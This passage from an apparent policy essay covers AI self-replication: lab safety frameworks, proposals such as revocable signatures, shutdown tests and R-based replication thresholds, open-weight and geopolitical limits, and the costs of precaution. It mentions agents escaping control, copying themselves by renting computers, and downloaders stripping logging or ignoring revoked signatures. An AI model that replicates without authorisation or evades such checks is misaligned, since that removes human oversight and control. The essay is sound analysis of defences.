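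OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists autonomous replication only as a "research" category, so OpenAI studies it but has set no threshold that would trigger safeguards. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. The case for tracking replication is stronger now because success rates in Palisade's replication tests have risen sharply since the framework was published. OpenAI could start tracking it in the rewrite of the framework that Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

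In September 2026, OpenAI applied its highest threshold, Critical, in another area, cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra received this designation because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That skill could also help an agent copy itself, so safeguards against hacking give some protection against replication.

Anthropic's threshold concerns AI-assisted research that makes AI capabilities improve twice as fast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not. The two judgements are compatible, but they show how much the result depends on whether a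 company assesses one model or all its research.

Under Anthropic's current policy, dangerous capabilities don't automatically stop development. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months, and its senior executives, board and a separate trust can veto major advances. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments because Anthropic can change it at any time. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* in The Indian Express, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better.

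Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also focuses on AI research. One threshold is for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and another is for models that could, at about the same cost, replace any Google team working to improve AI. If a model reaches either threshold, the framework calls for tighter security and a review of the risks. The first version, from 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run more copies of themselves on rented computers, but the company later dropped it.

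Thresholds on a model's ability to do AI research are a poor substitute for thresholds on replication, because a small model might be able to copy itself and pass on changes even if it was no help to a leading laboratory. Müller and colleagues warn about this kind of system.

### Proposals for controlling AI reproduction

Müller and colleagues want people to keep central control over AI reproduction. To enforce this, a regulator would need to know how many copies of an agent exist, where they run and who authorised them. A company that runs a model only on its own computers could provide this information. Control would have to be nearly complete, because imperfect control favours the agents best at escaping it.

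Rana and Singh propose checking agents before release. Developers would have to show that an agent can't obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that developers could revoke, and an independent system would log risky actions. The agent would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance. Developers would also record the ancestry of its prompts, memories, tools and other inheritable parts for auditors to check.

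Most of these conditions are practical, but they don't measure how easily a system could evolve. Rana and Singh want regulators to use their five properties to measure this. Many commercial agents already have several of these properties, since they keep memories, use the internet and compete for customers. Regulators would therefore have to decide how much of each property, or which combinations, should lead to restrictions, and Rana and Singh give no figures for this.

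Karl Ulrich, writing in the journal *AI and Ethics*, describes how "digital proto-life" could evolve without general intelligence. One of his scenarios involves coding agents that modify themselves, another has companion chatbots that seek resources, and a third has trading bots that use companies to gain legal powers. He proposes four instruments:

- **Replication-rate thresholds** would trigger action when agents spread too fast. He models them on R₀, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune.
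- **A public vulnerability registry** would list known faults in self-modifying code. It could help developers find other agents with the same fault, though attackers could read it too.
- **Digital biosafety levels** would require stricter containment for more dangerous systems, as laboratories do for viruses.
- **Adaptive regulatory sandboxes** would let developers try new systems under a regulator's supervision, with rules that change as the regulator learns more.

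Suppose each copy of an agent makes one new copy every five days on average and survives for ten days before someone removes it. R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is then 2, and one agent becomes 1,024 after ten generations. If defenders remove copies after four days, R falls to 0.8, and 1,000 agents shrink to about 107 after ten generations. An agent that spreads without permission should therefore cause alarm when R is above 1. Authorised copies shouldn't count, or any popular AI service would exceed the threshold.

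An average can hide the most dangerous agents, though. Suppose 990 copies have an R of 0.5 and ten have an R of 1.5. The average is 0.51, so the population seems to be dying out. After ten generations, about one copy of the first kind is left, but about 577 of the second. Investigators would therefore need to estimate R for each lineage. Cloud companies and security firms might be able to do this by tracing infected computers, but only after the agents had begun to spread. Before release, testers could measure R only on simulated networks, where the result depends heavily on the defences they choose.

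### Open models and rival countries

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can reliably count the copies or recall them. This is a serious problem for central control and also weakens the safeguards that Rana and Singh propose. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its logging or ignore a revoked signature, unless the computers it runs on refuse unsigned agents. Investigators could still estimate one lineage's replication rate without the developer's help, but they could infer little from it about another lineage that someone had modified separately.

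Rival countries make all these measures harder to enforce. A government that required signatures or shutdown tests might worry that its developers would fall behind foreign competitors. Cloud companies abroad might refuse to share the data that investigators need to estimate replication rates. A regulator can set a biosafety level, but it can't inspect a laboratory in a country that doesn't cooperate.

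In September 2026 OpenAI proposed international technical standards, including shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), national governments would decide whether to put the standards into law, and OpenAI doesn't intend them as licensing or compulsory checks before release. This might make the standards easier for countries to accept, but any country could ignore them. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI opposes fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

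Outside experts are starting to get the access that enforcement would require. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards, with access to source code, training data and monitoring systems where needed. Their announced work concerns alignment and monitoring, but auditors with similar access could also check ancestry records. OpenAI took this step under political pressure, and it had also promised independent assessments of its safety controls in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the US government and leading AI companies. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks companies' safety frameworks may eventually have to become mandatory standards.

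### The cost of precaution

Restrictions can also do harm. Boudry objects that the precautionary principle accounts for the dangers of a new technology but not the benefits lost without it. He argues that banning Golden Rice, a crop modified to provide vitamin A, caused tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. A ban on evolutionary search would likewise mean losing benefits such as the computing capacity that AlphaEvolve recovered for Google.

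Narrower rules also have drawbacks. Schnurr warns that if too many updates count as substantial modifications, providers may avoid new assessments by no longer improving their systems. A hospital might then have to keep using an agent with a known fault. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, which smaller companies might struggle to afford.

Suppose a rule costs society $1 billion a year in lost benefits and makes a $1 trillion disaster less likely. The rule is worth having if it reduces the yearly chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. If it reduces the chance by only 0.01 points, it costs ten times as much as it saves. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this probability for evolving agents, so we can't use this calculation to decide whether an expensive rule is justified. Boudry notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein,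 a longstanding critic of the precautionary principle, also makes an exception for catastrophic risks.

One reader of Boudry's essay finds it reassuring that computer viruses and worms have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet, partly because an industry works to stop them. But viruses and worms can't learn from their failures and pass on the lessons, as a self-modifying agent might. Waiting for evidence of harm could also make a rule harder to enforce, since nobody can recall agents that have already spread.

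Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would block few useful products, because companies can start as many copies of their agents as they need and rarely depend on agents that spread without permission. The ban would need a careful definition, because a company may let its software start extra agents automatically when many customers call. It could apply only to agents that can make copies nobody has authorised. Breaking into computers is already a crime in many countries, so the ban would matter most for agents that spread by renting computers.

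A ban on release wouldn't prevent every escape. Criminals could ignore it, and it might not apply to accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI didn't intend. Preventing such accidents requires rules on containment during development, when most of the EU's high-risk rules don't yet apply.
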